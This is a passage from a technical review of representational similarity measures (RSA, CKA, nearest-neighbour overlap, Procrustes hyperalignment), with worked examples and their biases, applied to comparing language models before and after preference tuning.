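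The procedure leaves open which function compares two patterns and which compares two tables. *ReSi* (2024), a benchmark of similarity measures, describes these as the inner and outer functions.

For the inner function, Kriegeskorte and colleagues used the correlation distance, $1-r$, where $r$ is the Pearson correlation between two patterns across units. Unlike the squared Euclidean distance, $\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2$, it ignores differences in the patterns' means and scales.

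Diedrichsen, Berlot and colleagues (*Comparing representational geometries using whitened unbiased-distance-matrix similarity*, 2020) base the choice of outer function on what the distances mean. A rank correlation such as Spearman's suits a hypothesis about only the order of the distances, for example that prompts on one topic lie closer together than prompts on different topics. Pearson correlation also uses the relative sizes of the gaps between distances, and cosine similarity additionally treats a distance of zero as meaningful.

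Much of the RSA literature deals with measurement noise, which makes distances look larger than they are. Diedrichsen and colleagues correct for it by multiplying pattern differences from independent recordings, so that the noise averages out. A language model reading a fixed prompt has practically no such noise. But there is noise if each row of the matrix is an average over a few sampled answers, because different samples would give a different average.

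### CKA

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, brought CKA into the study of neural networks. It also compares tables, but of similarities instead of distances. Let $X$ and $Y$ be the activation matrices of two models on the same $n$ prompts. First subtract from every column its own mean, which gives $\tilde X$ and $\tilde Y$. With the usual linear version, the score is

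$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert \tilde Y^{\top}\tilde X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert \tilde X^{\top}\tilde X\rVert_F\,\lVert \tilde Y^{\top}\tilde Y\rVert_F}.$$

The Frobenius norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The numerator adds up the squared dot products between every unit of one model and every unit of the other, so it needs no pairing of units. The same number comes out of the tables of dot products between prompts. With $K=\tilde X\tilde X^{\top}$ and $L=\tilde Y\tilde Y^{\top}$,

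$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\lVert K\rVert_F\,\lVert L\rVert_F},$$

which is the cosine between the two tables, each read as one long list. It runs from 0 to 1. The first form is cheaper when there are more prompts than units, and the second when there are more units than prompts.

Centring removes whatever a model's representations share across all prompts. If both models added the same large vector to every representation, that vector would dominate every dot product without centring, and the two tables would look nearly identical even if the representations were otherwise unrelated.

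Kornblith and colleagues tested CKA on ten image classifiers with identical designs and different random starting weights. For each layer of one network, they found the most similar layer in another and counted how often it was the corresponding one. CKA identified the corresponding layer 99.3% of the time and linear regression 45.4%. Several variants of canonical correlation analysis, an older method that looks for matching directions regardless of their size, did so between 1% and 15% of the time. The gap was much smaller in transformers, the type of network behind language models, where every method did reasonably well. The test shows that CKA can recognize corresponding layers, but it did not examine whether CKA detects a loss of directions.

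### Four prompts by hand

Three hypothetical models each represent four prompts: (1) a metaphor about time, (2) a metaphor about hope, (3) a definition of time and (4) a definition of hope. Model A has a single axis that separates metaphors from definitions, Model B has a single axis that separates time from hope, and Model C has both axes.

| Prompt | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Metaphor, time | 1 | 1 | (1, 1) |
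| 2. Metaphor, hope | 1 | −1 | (1, −1) |
| 3. Definition, time | −1 | 1 | (−1, 1) |
| 4. Definition, hope | −1 | −1 | (−1, −1) |

Every column already has mean zero, so centring changes nothing. With $a=(1,1,-1,-1)$ and $b=(1,-1,1,-1)$, we have $a\cdot a=b\cdot b=4$ and $a\cdot b=0$. For A and B, the numerator of CKA is $(a\cdot b)^2=0$, so the score is 0. C has columns $a$ and $b$, so the numerator for A and C is $4^2+0^2=16$. The denominator is $4\times\sqrt{4^2+4^2}\approx 22.6$, so the score is 0.71.

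RSA starts from the squared distances:

| Pair | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 1–3 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 1–4 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 2–3 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 2–4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 3–4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The Pearson correlation is 0.5 between A and C, and −0.5 between A and B. Unsquared distances or Spearman's correlation would give the same values because each column contains only two different numbers.

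CKA and RSA rank the pairs in the same order but give different values because of centring. A squared distance is made of dot products: $D_{ij}=K_{ii}+K_{jj}-2K_{ij}$. Double centring subtracts each row's mean and each column's mean from the distance table and adds back the overall mean. This removes $K_{ii}$, which is constant along each row, and $K_{jj}$, which is constant along each column, leaving $-2K$. The factor of −2 cancels in a cosine. As Williams (2025) points out in *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment*, linear CKA is therefore RSA with squared Euclidean distances, double centring and a cosine. Diedrichsen and colleagues reach the same formula from statistics. Distances that involve the same prompt are correlated because they depend on the same representation, and a cosine that corrects for those correlations is linear CKA.

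Pearson correlation subtracts only a single overall mean, and a plain cosine subtracts nothing.

| Method, from squared distances | A and B | A and C |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine, no centring | 0.5 | 0.87 |
| Pearson correlation | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Cosine after double centring (linear CKA) | 0 | 0.71 |

The same two models can come out as moderately similar, opposed or unrelated depending on centring, a step that a methods section may not mention. Distances are never negative, so without centring their cosine has a lower bound, which Williams shows is one third for three points in a plane. Shuffling the labels of A's four prompts and comparing the result with A gives an average Pearson correlation of 0 but an average CKA of one third. Zero is therefore not the chance level for CKA, and raw values need a baseline that reflects the number of prompts.

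The methods often agree about which systems are more alike. A brain-imaging study, *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025), repeated its analysis with different similarity measures. Its results across brain regions correlated at 0.99 between the Pearson and Spearman versions of RSA, and at 0.91 between Pearson RSA and CKA. But CKA made one visual area appear more aligned and another less aligned, which the researchers attribute to CKA's sensitivity to a few dominant components.

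### What changes a score and what does not

Rotating the activations preserves the dot products between prompts, and therefore their Euclidean distances. Multiplying every activation by the same constant rescales the whole table, but the normalization in either method cancels this. Whether other changes affect the result depends on the version of RSA or CKA.

| Change to one model | Linear CKA | RSA: squared distances, Pearson | RSA: $1-r$, Spearman |
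|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder the units | Same | Same | Same |
| Rotate the space | Same | Same | Can change |
| Multiply all activations by one constant | Same | Same | Same |
| Add the same vector to every prompt | Same | Same | Can change |
| Rescale each prompt's vector separately | Can change | Can change | Same |
| Stretch one direction | Can change | Can change | Can change |
| Distort the distances but keep their order | Can change | Can change | Same |

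The last column is easy to misread. The correlation distance subtracts each pattern's average across units, and a rotation can change that average. RSA as Kriegeskorte and colleagues first used it is therefore invariant to reordering the units but not to rotation in general.

A similarity score should not ignore stretching too, even though the next layer of a network could undo any invertible linear change. Kornblith and colleagues prove that if a score ignores all such changes, and the model has at least as many units as there are prompts, then all full-rank representations get the same score. With 4,096 units and 1,000 prompts, such a score could not be used to tell models apart.

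But sensitivity to stretching also means that rescaling or duplicating features changes linear CKA even when this adds no information, as *Contravariance Theory* (2026) shows. If model C gains an exact copy of its metaphor unit, its CKA with the original C drops from 1 to 0.95.

Measures that ignore rotation also miss whether individual units match across models. Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025), in *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, scored how well the units of separately trained image networks pair off one to one, then randomly rotated one network's activations and scored the pairs again. Across the layers of one architecture, ResNet18, the scores ranged from 0.20 to 0.72 before the rotation and from 0.15 to 0.58 after it. Separately trained networks evidently share some individual units as well as an overall geometry. If preference tuning made models' individual units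 match more closely without changing that geometry, linear CKA would stay the same.

An RSA or CKA score describes how similar two models are on a particular set of prompts, and it can change with a different set. Ciernik, Linhardt and colleagues (2024), in *Training objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, compared 64 vision models on 23 image datasets. Pairs of models with very high or very low average similarity scored consistently across datasets, but the scores of pairs in between varied a good deal. Spearman RSA and a version of CKA that emphasizes nearby points gave similar results, so the variation did not come from the choice of score.

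### Similarity can stay put while both models collapse

The four-prompt models can stand for two language models before and after tuning. A and B each use one direction, and C uses two.

| Before tuning | After tuning | Directions in each model | CKA between the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| C and C | A and B | 2 → 1 | 1 → 0 |
| C and C | A and A | 2 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| A and B | C and C | 1 → 2 | 0 → 1 |
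| A and B | A and A | 1 → 1 | 0 → 1 |

In the top two rows, each model loses one of its two directions. Their similarity falls from 1 to 0 if they keep different directions and stays at 1 if they keep the same one. In the third row, the models become identical by each gaining a direction, so rising similarity doesn't necessarily mean collapse. Neither a rise nor a fall in similarity is enough by itself to show compression.

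Comparing a tuned model with its own base does not solve this, because CKA is symmetric. A model that changes from C to A has the same CKA with its base, 0.71, as one that changes from A to C. CKA also does not detect uniform shrinkage. If tuning pulled all the representations to a tenth of their former distance from the mean, CKA with the base model would be exactly 1.

Even when one knows that directions have disappeared, CKA tends to understate the loss. If a model starts with $d$ equally strong directions and keeps $m$ of them unchanged, its CKA with its former self is $\sqrt{m/d}$. A score of 0.9 is thus compatible with losing 19% of the directions, and a score of 0.5 with losing three quarters. Real directions are far from equally strong, which makes matters worse. Kornblith and colleagues rewrite CKA as

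$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\lambda_i\,\mu_j\,(u_i\cdot v_j)^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j\mu_j^2}},$$

where $\lambda_i$ and $u_i$ are the eigenvalues and unit eigenvectors of $K$, and $\mu_j$ and $v_j$ are those of $L$. Each eigenvalue is proportional to the variance along one direction, so high-variance directions dominate the sum.

Suppose C's metaphor axis is three times as long as its topic axis, so that it carries 90% of the variance. If we delete the topic axis, CKA and Pearson RSA between the original and the reduced version are both still 0.99, although the representations no longer distinguish time from hope. Spearman RSA falls to 0.87 because it compares the ranks of the distances, which gives more weight to small differences among the long distances. Kornblith and colleagues found a similar pattern in trained image classifiers. Two networks agreed mainly along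 their highest-variance directions, and they shared only about 10 of 64 directions in the layer before the output.

Detecting compression requires a separate measure of how spread out each model's representations are, such as effective rank, which counts the directions that carry variance. Similarity scores then show whether the models kept the same directions.

RSA and CKA are also of little direct use for studying within-prompt spread. Both require row 7 of one matrix to correspond to row 7 of the other, and there is no reason to match one model's seventh sampled answer with another's. Giving both models the same fixed set of answers to read restores the correspondence, but the comparison then measures how they represent given text, not the variety of their own answers.

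### Neighbour overlap

CKA and RSA use all pairs of prompts, including pairs that have nothing to do with each other. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argued that different networks are converging on a shared representation of the world, and considered CKA too strict for their purpose. It may not matter, they write, whether two models agree on exactly how similar an orange is to Bill Gates. They used mutual $k$-nearest neighbours instead. For each input $i$, let $N_X(i)$ and $N_Y(i)$ be its $k$ nearest neighbours in the two models. The score is the average share of neighbours in common:

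$$m_{\mathrm{NN}}=\frac{1}{nk}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|N_X(i)\cap N_Y(i)\right|.$$

A score of 1 means that every input has the same neighbours in both models, and 0 means that no input has any in common. A related score, $k$-NN Jaccard similarity, divides the number of shared neighbours by the number of distinct neighbours across both sets. If two models share 5 of an input's 10 neighbours, the formula above gives 0.5 and Jaccard gives 0.33. Huh and colleagues give the formula above, but their summary table describes the Jaccard version, so it is worth checking which one a given implementation computes.

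Neighbour-based measures depend only on which items are in each neighbour set. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) note in *From Plato to Aristotle* that a nonlinear change to all the distances can lower CKA without changing any neighbour set, as long as it preserves the order of the distances. CKA can also be high when the neighbour sets have no members in common.

Suppose tuning teaches models A and B to separate requests they refuse from requests they answer. Take eight prompts, four of each kind, where each group of four has the same design as before, with two formats and two topics. Within each group, A still arranges prompts by format and B by topic, but both models now also have a refusal axis, with coordinates of 3 and −3. Adding this axis raises their CKA from 0 to 0.99, although refusal is the only distinction they share. The nearest neighbour of each prompt is the one with the same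 format in A and the one with the same topic in B, so neighbour overlap at $k=1$ is 0.

The reverse is also possible. Suppose there are four topics with two paraphrases each, and both models put the paraphrases of a topic at the same point. Model A places the topics at −3, −1, 1 and 3 along a line, and model B places them at 1, −3, 3 and −1. In both models, the nearest neighbour of each paraphrase is the other paraphrase of the same topic, so neighbour overlap at $k=1$ is 1, but CKA is 0.

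Local agreement is the better measure when the hypothesis concerns fine groupings, for instance whether tuned models have come to treat the same requests as near-equivalents. It also helps when one obvious division of the prompts would otherwise dominate the score. A global score is better for hypotheses about the broad layout, such as how far apart whole categories lie. Neither detects compression. For example, when C's metaphor axis is three times as long as its topic axis, deleting the topic axis leaves every nearest neighbour unchanged.

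CKNNA (centered kernel nearest-neighbour alignment) is a compromise that Huh and colleagues also define. It computes the CKA sum over neighbouring pairs only:

$$\mathrm{CKNNA}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\alpha_{ij}K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\alpha^{K}_{ij}K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\alpha^{L}_{ij}L_{ij}^2}}.$$

Here $\alpha_{ij}$ is 1 if $j$ is among the $k$ nearest neighbours of $i$ in both models and 0 otherwise, while $\alpha^K_{ij}$ and $\alpha^L_{ij}$ are defined the same way for each model alone. Neighbours that the models don't share therefore lower the score. *RL's Razor* (2025), a study of forgetting in tuned language models, prints a version with the shared $\alpha_{ij}$ in all three places. As written, that formula leaves out unshared neighbours, so it would return 1 or −1 if the models had just one neighbouring pair in common.

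Both neighbour scores depend on $k$. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) observes that mutual nearest-neighbour overlap rises to 1 as $k$ approaches the size of the set, however different the representations are. Unrelated representations of $n$ items share about $k/(n-1)$ of their neighbours by chance, or about 1% for the 10 neighbours among 1,000 images that Huh and colleagues used for vision models. Shi and colleagues add that enlarging the set while keeping $k$ fixed makes the neighbourhoods tighter, so the score measures finer agreement and can fall even though the models have not changed.

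The choice between local and global scores affected Huh and colleagues' conclusion. Most measures ranked pairs of their 78 vision models in much the same order. Between language and vision models, however, the trend towards greater alignment was clearest for small $k$ and less conclusive for large $k$. They had turned to neighbour overlap after CKA showed only a very weak trend, so their evidence for convergence concerns neighbourhoods. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) concludes more generally that a rise in one similarity score does not imply convergence in every aspect of the geometry. A claim that tuned models have "converged" should therefore name the score, the prompts and, for a neighbour score, both $k$ and $n$.

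## Aligning many models in a common space: hyperalignment

RSA, CKA and neighbour overlap each reduce the comparison of two models to one number. Hyperalignment places any number of systems in a shared set of coordinates, so one can see how far each system departs from the group. Neuroscientists developed it to compare brains.

### One film, many brains

In *A Common, High-Dimensional Model of the Representational Space*, Haxby, Guntupalli and colleagues (2011) scanned the brains of 21 people while they watched the film *Raiders of the Lost Ark*. They recorded activity in 1,000 voxels, or small volumes of tissue, in each person's ventral temporal cortex, which responds to faces, objects and other complex images. Each person's data formed a matrix with 2,205 rows, one per time point, and one column per voxel. Everyone watched the same scenes in the same order, so row 900 stood for the same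 moment in every matrix.

For each hemisphere of each brain, the researchers computed a rotation that brought its rows as close as possible to the group's average rows. They then tested whether a classifier trained only on other people's data worked on a new person. In the film test, they fitted the rotations on one half of the film and took 18-second segments from the other half. The classifier compared a person's activity during a segment with the other viewers' average activity during that segment and more than 1,000 others, and picked the closest match. For two further tests, they fitted the rotations on the whole film and used still pictures from separate experiments.

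| Test | Chance | Anatomical alignment | Hyperalignment | Classifier from the person's own data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film segments | under 1% | 32.0% | 70.6% | not possible |
| Seven kinds of face and object | 14.3% | 44.6% | 63.9% | 63.2% |
| Six animal species | 16.7% | 37.4% | 68.0% | 68.9% |

Anatomical alignment matches voxels only by their position in the brain. After hyperalignment, other people's data worked about as well as the person's own. The common space was also fairly compact, since 35 dimensions gave about the same accuracy as all 1,000.

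In 2016 Guntupalli and colleagues extended the method to the whole cortex by fitting a separate rotation in each of thousands of small, overlapping patches and combining the results. *A computational model of shared fine-scale structure in the human connectome* (Guntupalli, Feilong and Haxby, 2018) reports how well this version identified 15-second segments of the same film for 11 viewers. Averaged over brain regions, accuracy was 1.0% with anatomical alignment and 13.7% with hyperalignment. Hyperalignment's accuracy is probably so much lower here than in the first experiment because each patch held only about 235 voxels and the average includes regions far from the visual system. *An fMRI dataset in response to “The Grand Budapest Hotel”* reports a similar analysis of another film, with a mean accuracy of 16.6% and a maximum of 71%, where chance was below 0.1%.

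### Finding the rotation

Let $X$ hold one system's activations and $M$ the target, both with $n$ rows and $d$ columns and with each column's mean subtracted. The orthogonal Procrustes problem is to find the orthogonal matrix $Q$, a rotation that may include a reflection, for which $XQ$ is closest to $M$. The squared distance expands to

$$\lVert XQ-M\rVert_F^2=\lVert X\rVert_F^2+\lVert M\rVert_F^2-2\,\mathrm{tr}(Q^{\top}X^{\top}M).$$

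Only the last term depends on $Q$, so the best rotation makes that trace as large as possible. The singular value decomposition writes $X^{\top}M=USV^{\top}$, where $U$ and $V$ are orthogonal and $S$ is diagonal with entries $s_k\ge 0$. The trace then equals $\mathrm{tr}(SW)$ with $W=V^{\top}Q^{\top}U$. Since $W$ is also orthogonal, none of its entries exceeds 1, and the trace cannot exceed $\sum_k s_k$. It reaches that value when $W$ is the identity, which means

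$$Q=UV^{\top},\qquad \min_Q\lVert XQ-M\rVert_F^2=\lVert X\rVert_F^2+\lVert M\rVert_F^2-2\sum_k s_k .$$

Model C from the four-prompt example has columns $a$ (metaphor or definition) and $b$ (time or hope). Suppose a model D has the same two columns in the opposite order. Then $X^{\top}M$ has zeros on the diagonal and 4 in the other two entries. Both singular values are 4, $Q$ swaps the columns back, and the remaining distance is $8+8-2\times 8=0$.

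CKA uses the same singular values but squares them, so its numerator is $\sum_k s_k^2$. In the earlier example, deleting C's weaker axis left CKA at 0.99. The corresponding Procrustes similarity, $\sum_k s_k/(\lVert X\rVert_F\lVert M\rVert_F)$, is 0.95, and the squared distance is exactly the 10% of the variance that the deleted axis carried.

With more than two systems there is no given target, so the algorithm has to build one:

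1. Choose one system as the reference. Rotate a second onto it and average the two, rotate a third onto that average, and continue through the group.
2. Rotate every system onto the result and average all of them. This average is the template.
3. Rotate every system onto the template and keep those rotations.

In the first pass, Haxby and colleagues averaged the current reference with each new person's data, so the last person counted as much as all the earlier ones combined. The second pass weights everyone equally, but the result could still depend somewhat on the starting point, so it is worth repeating the procedure from different starting points.

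The rotation minimizes the distance on the data used to fit it, so a small distance there proves little. Neuroscientists therefore test the fitted rotations on other stimuli. For instance, *Modeling Semantic Encoding in a Common Neural Representational Space* fitted them on three of four scanning runs of a nature documentary and tested them on the fourth, holding out each run in turn.

### Why rotate instead of regress

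Rotating a system's representations does not change how spread out they are. The covariance of $XQ$ is proportional to $Q^{\top}X^{\top}XQ$, which has the same eigenvalues as $X^{\top}X$, so the total variance and effective rank stay the same.

Linear regression, unlike a rotation, can stretch any direction by any amount. Suppose tuning shrinks C's topic axis to a hundredth of its length, so that time and hope become almost indistinguishable. Regression from the tuned model back to the original multiplies that axis by 100 and fits perfectly. Canonical correlation analysis also gives two perfect correlations, because it doesn't depend on the size of directions. But after the best rotation, the squared distance is 3.92, or 49% of the original model's total variance of 8.

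If the topic axis had disappeared completely, regression from the tuned model to the original could not recover it. But regression from the original to the tuned model would still fit perfectly, because the original contains everything the tuned model has. Researchers who computed only that second score would therefore not detect the loss.

Rotation is not always the best choice for other purposes. In their later review, Haxby and colleagues write that slightly relaxing strict orthogonality improved accuracy when classifying a new person's brain activity, but that canonical correlation did worse than rotation unless they constrained it to be mostly orthogonal. A slight relaxation might therefore be acceptable for transferring a classifier between models, but not for measuring lost spread.

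The whole-cortex version also fails to preserve spread, because the combined map from thousands of patches is no longer orthogonal and gives less weight to voxels with noisy or unshared activity. Guntupalli and colleagues measured the effect of this filtering in a variant that aligns connectivity profiles, which record how strongly each location's activity correlates with activity elsewhere in the cortex. The full method raised the correlation between one person's profiles and other people's from 0.15 to 0.67, while filtering alone raised it to 0.22. Most of the gain came from better alignment, but even that much filtering would be a problem in a study of collapse, because the method itself would be removing variance.

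Preprocessing can also hide shrinkage. Haxby and colleagues standardized each voxel before alignment. Standardizing every unit of a language model gives each one a variance of 1 both before and after tuning, which removes any overall shrinkage from the data. Subtracting each unit's mean is enough, and it preserves the shrinkage.

### What alignment leaves over

Neuroscientists first used hyperalignment to find what people share, but they also study the differences that remain. In *Reliable individual differences in fine-grained cortical functional architecture*, Feilong, Nastase and colleagues (2018) tested whether these differences are real or noise. They built a common space from 11 people and fitted rotations for 20 others on the first half of the film. They then divided the second half into two parts and, for each part, made a table of how similar every pair of people was. If the differences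 were noise, the two tables would not agree.

The average correlation between the tables was 0.540 after anatomical alignment and 0.693 after hyperalignment, and it rose in 82% of the cortical patches. People's cortical patterns looked more alike after hyperalignment, but the remaining differences between them were more consistent. According to the review by Haxby and colleagues, differences in fine-scale patterns also predict cognitive traits such as general intelligence better than differences in coarse patterns do.

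The same check would work for language models. One would compute the distance between every pair of models on two separate sets of prompts, then correlate the two sets of distances. Measurements of language models have almost no noise, so a low correlation would mean that the differences between models depend on the prompts, or that the rotations fitted badly.

The size of the remaining differences gives a measure of variety for a whole population of models. Let $Y_i=X_iQ_i$ be the aligned activations of model $i$, and let $M$ be the average of all $N$ of them. The average squared distance to the template, as a share of the average total variance, is

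$$V=\frac{\sum_i\lVert Y_i-M\rVert_F^2}{\sum_i\lVert Y_i\rVert_F^2}=1-\frac{N\lVert M\rVert_F^2}{\sum_i\lVert Y_i\rVert_F^2}.$$

$V$ is 0 when the models differ only by a rotation. With the best rotations, $V$ is at most $1-1/N$ on the prompts used for fitting, so the upper bound is 0.5 for two models and 0.9 for ten. A comparison of $V$ before and after tuning should therefore use the same number of models, or rescale $V$ by $N/(N-1)$ so that the upper bound is always 1. If tuning makes the models' internal representations more similar, $V$ should fall.

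Small examples show what else can change it. Model A has only the metaphor axis, model B has only the topic axis, and model C has both. The last two rows use the eight-prompt version from the discussion of neighbour overlap, where tuning adds a strong axis that separates refused requests from answered ones.

| Two models | Average squared distance to template | Average total variance (sum of squares) | $V$ |
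|---|---|---|---|
| C and C | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| A and A | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| A and B | 2 | 4 | 0.50 |
| A and B, eight prompts | 4 | 8 | 0.50 |
| A and B, eight prompts, plus a shared refusal axis | 4 | 80 | 0.05 |

Between the first row and the second, both models lose half their directions but $V$ does not change, so $V$, like CKA, cannot detect compression inside a model. $V$ can also mislead when models gain one large thing in common. In the last two rows, this makes it fall by nine tenths, although the models disagree about format and topic exactly as much as before. Preference tuning plausibly has this effect, since it teaches many models similar rules about refusals. Reporting the distance and the total variance separately exposes the problem, as does computing $V$ within the answered requests alone.

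Activations differ in scale between model families, and a model with large activations would dominate the template. Dividing each matrix by its Frobenius norm prevents this, but the original norms are worth recording because a fall in them after tuning may itself be a finding. The base models and the tuned models also need separate templates. Distances from the tuned models to a template of base models would reflect both how much the tuned models differ from one another and how far tuning moved them from the base models.

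### Distances that obey the triangle inequality

Williams and colleagues gave Procrustes distances a firmer mathematical basis in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (2021). In statistics, the "shape" of a set of points is what remains after one ignores differences such as position and rotation. They defined a family of distances between these shapes, with Euclidean and angular versions. In the simplest case, the Euclidean distance is the square root of the Procrustes minimum above, and the angular distance is the angle whose cosine is the Procrustes similarity.

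Both satisfy the triangle inequality, which says that the direct distance between two models is never longer than a detour through a third. The proof for the Euclidean version takes one line. Let $Q_1$ rotate $Y$ onto $X$ and $Q_2$ rotate $Z$ onto $Y$. Then

$$d(X,Z)\le\lVert X-ZQ_2Q_1\rVert_F\le\lVert X-YQ_1\rVert_F+\lVert YQ_1-ZQ_2Q_1\rVert_F=d(X,Y)+d(Y,Z).$$

The last step works because the extra rotation $Q_1$ leaves lengths unchanged. With regression in place of rotation it would fail.

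Subtracting CKA from 1 does not give a distance in this sense. In the four-prompt example, A and B each have a CKA of 0.71 with C and of 0 with each other. The "distance" from A to B would therefore be 1, while the distances from A to C and from C to B would add up to only 0.58. The Procrustes angles are 90° from A to B and 45° from each to C, which satisfies the triangle inequality. Clustering methods and maps of many models often assume that distances satisfy it. The inequality also limits how far apart tuned models can be. If two of them each lie within 10° of a common base, they cannot be more than 20° apart, however differently they were tuned.

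*Neural Networks as Paths through the Space of Representations* (2022) applies the family to the layers of networks and describes its two settings. The first, $p$, is the number of dimensions to which each representation is reduced or padded. The second, $\alpha$, controls how much each representation is whitened, which means rescaled to make all directions equally strong. The paper used $p=100$ and $\alpha=0$, which whitens fully and makes very different layers easier to compare. Detecting lost spread requires $\alpha=1$, which leaves the strengths of the directions unchanged.

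### Procrustes comparisons of networks

Kapoor and colleagues made the largest comparison of this kind. They fitted a linear map, a rotation and a one-to-one matching of units for many pairs of networks and layers. They scored each fit by the correlation between one network's mapped activations and the other's, averaged over five rounds of cross-validation.

In image networks that differed only in their random starting weights, linear maps did only slightly better than rotations, so separately trained networks seem to differ mainly by a rotation. Comparing the two kinds of map before and after preference tuning may also help show how tuning changes a language model's representations. If linear maps began to fit much better than rotations on new prompts after tuning, then tuning probably stretched or squashed some directions.

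Alignment was strongest in the early layers. Training mattered more in the deeper half, where the average rotation score was almost six times that of untrained networks, compared with about two and a half times in the early half. On 17 sets of unusual images, such as stylized pictures, the early layers stayed aligned while the later ones diverged, more so on sets where the networks were less accurate.

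Most of the alignment appeared within the first pass through the training data, long before accuracy peaked. Kapoor and colleagues found something similar in Pythia, a family of small open language models. They compared 160-million-parameter copies that differed only in their random seed, on sentences from a standard similarity benchmark. Alignment peaked after roughly 8 to 10 billion tokens, then levelled off or fell slightly, although next-token prediction kept improving up to 300 billion. They conclude that shared data and architecture drive convergence more than the final solution to the task, but acknowledge that their scores might miss later, subtler changes.

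Models trained on similar data may already have closely aligned representations before preference tuning begins, which leaves less room for tuning to increase the alignment. However, the Pythia result may not carry over to the models people most want to compare, because those come from different developers, while the Pythia copies shared all their training data.

As of late 2026, no published study appears to have applied hyperalignment to language models before and after preference tuning. Researchers have used Procrustes alignment to compare individual tuned models with their bases, but that measures how far each model drifted, not how much a population of models varies. The closest study is *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026), which compares six preference-tuning algorithms on three model architectures. It uses linear probes, which test whether a simple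 classifier can read a property from the activations, and two methods that break activations into features. DPO and a related method, ORPO, often made preferences harder to read from the activations, partly by rotating and weakening features. PPO, the algorithm used in classic RLHF, largely preserved the original geometry. The effects varied with the architecture.

If DPO rotates features, Procrustes alignment will hide that part of DPO's effect, though any weakening of features would remain visible. Models tuned from the same base already have matching units, so one can measure their differences both with and without alignment. The gap between the two results shows how much of the change was a rotation.

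### Applying it to language models

Models rarely have the same number of units. The simplest fix is to add columns of zeros to the narrower matrix, which changes no distances. Another is to reduce every model to the same number $p$ of principal components, the directions of greatest variance. This makes the fit more stable but distorts the geometry, and the discarded directions may be the ones that tuning weakened. The same $p$ may also keep 95% of one model's variance and 80% of another's, so the results should include the share kept for each model.

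Models also differ in their number of layers. In the Pythia comparison, layers at similar relative depths aligned best, even between models of different sizes, so it is reasonable to compare the layers a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through each model. Choosing the best-matching layer separately at each stage would bias the comparison, because a layer can match better by luck.

Overfitting is the most serious difficulty, because a rotation in 4,096 dimensions has about 8.4 million free parameters. Suppose the matrices for two models contain independent random numbers, for 100 prompts and 4,096 units. With so many dimensions, the 100 rows of each matrix are nearly orthogonal and similar in length, so a rotation can map one set almost exactly onto the other. The Procrustes similarity on those prompts is about 0.99 and $V$ is close to zero, even though the two models have nothing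 in common. On new prompts the similarity drops to about 0. Even with 40,960 prompts, ten per dimension, the fitted similarity is still about 0.27.

Real activations concentrate their variance in fewer directions, which changes these numbers and makes the amount of overfitting depend on how many directions the activations occupy. Preference tuning may change that number, so a shift in $V$ on the fitting prompts could be an artefact. Fitting the rotations on one set of prompts and computing $V$ on another avoids this bias, though a poor fit will then make the models look more different than they are. The brain studies had more samples per dimension. Haxby and colleagues fitted 500 dimensions per hemisphere and needed about 1,700 time points, most of the film, to reach full accuracy.

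*Enhanced hyperalignment via spatial prior information* describes a version that also uses the positions of voxels to favour some rotations over others. It sets the strength of this preference by cross-validation within one half of the film. On the other half, its accuracy was about twice that of anatomical alignment. For models with a common base, it would be natural to favour leaving every unit where it is.

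The prompts used to fit the rotations need to be varied as well as numerous. When Haxby and colleagues fitted rotations on the pictures of faces and objects instead of the film, they could still classify those pictures with 62.9% accuracy. But they could classify film segments in the same ten people with only 17.6% accuracy, compared with 65.8% when they fitted the rotations on the film. Rotations from the film worked just as well for pictures of animals even after the researchers removed every scene with a monkey, dog, insect or bird. Rotations fitted only on requests for metaphors might likewise align models poorly on code, and the poor alignment would look like diversity among the models.

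## What inflates or hides similarity

Like Procrustes similarity, CKA comes out too high when there are few prompts and many units, even though it fits no rotation. Other features of the data can also raise or lower a score, and a few can be mistaken for an effect of tuning.

### Few prompts and many units

Suppose $X$ and $Y$ hold independent standard Gaussian numbers for $n$ prompts and $d$ units. The dot product of a prompt with itself is about $d$. Dot products between different prompts average zero and have a typical size of $\sqrt d$. In the numerator of CKA, the $n$ diagonal entries contribute about $nd^2$, while the other products have random signs and mostly cancel. The denominator contains the same $nd^2$, plus about $n^2d$ from the squared off-diagonal entries. So

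$$\mathrm{CKA}\approx\frac{nd^2}{nd^2+n^2d}=\frac{d}{d+n}.$$

| Prompts, with 4,096 units | CKA between unrelated data |
|---|---|
| 200 | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | 0.80 |
| 4,096 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 0.29 |
| 40,960 | 0.09 |

The diagonal inflates CKA because it only compares each prompt with itself. It also compresses real differences in similarity into a narrow range. If two models share enough structure for a CKA of 0.25 with unlimited prompts, $n=200$ prompts give about $(d+0.25n)/(d+n)=0.965$, barely above the 0.953 for unrelated data.

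Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, showed how bias in centered kernel alignment (CKA) can mislead a real comparison. They compared the layers of two image classifiers with brain recordings of people who saw the same images. Ordinary CKA rose from layer to layer, but it also rose after they shuffled the recordings so that none matched its image, so the rise alone was not evidence about the visual system. For magnetic recordings taken outside the head, the real and shuffled scores were equal.

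### Debiased CKA and the floor of real activations

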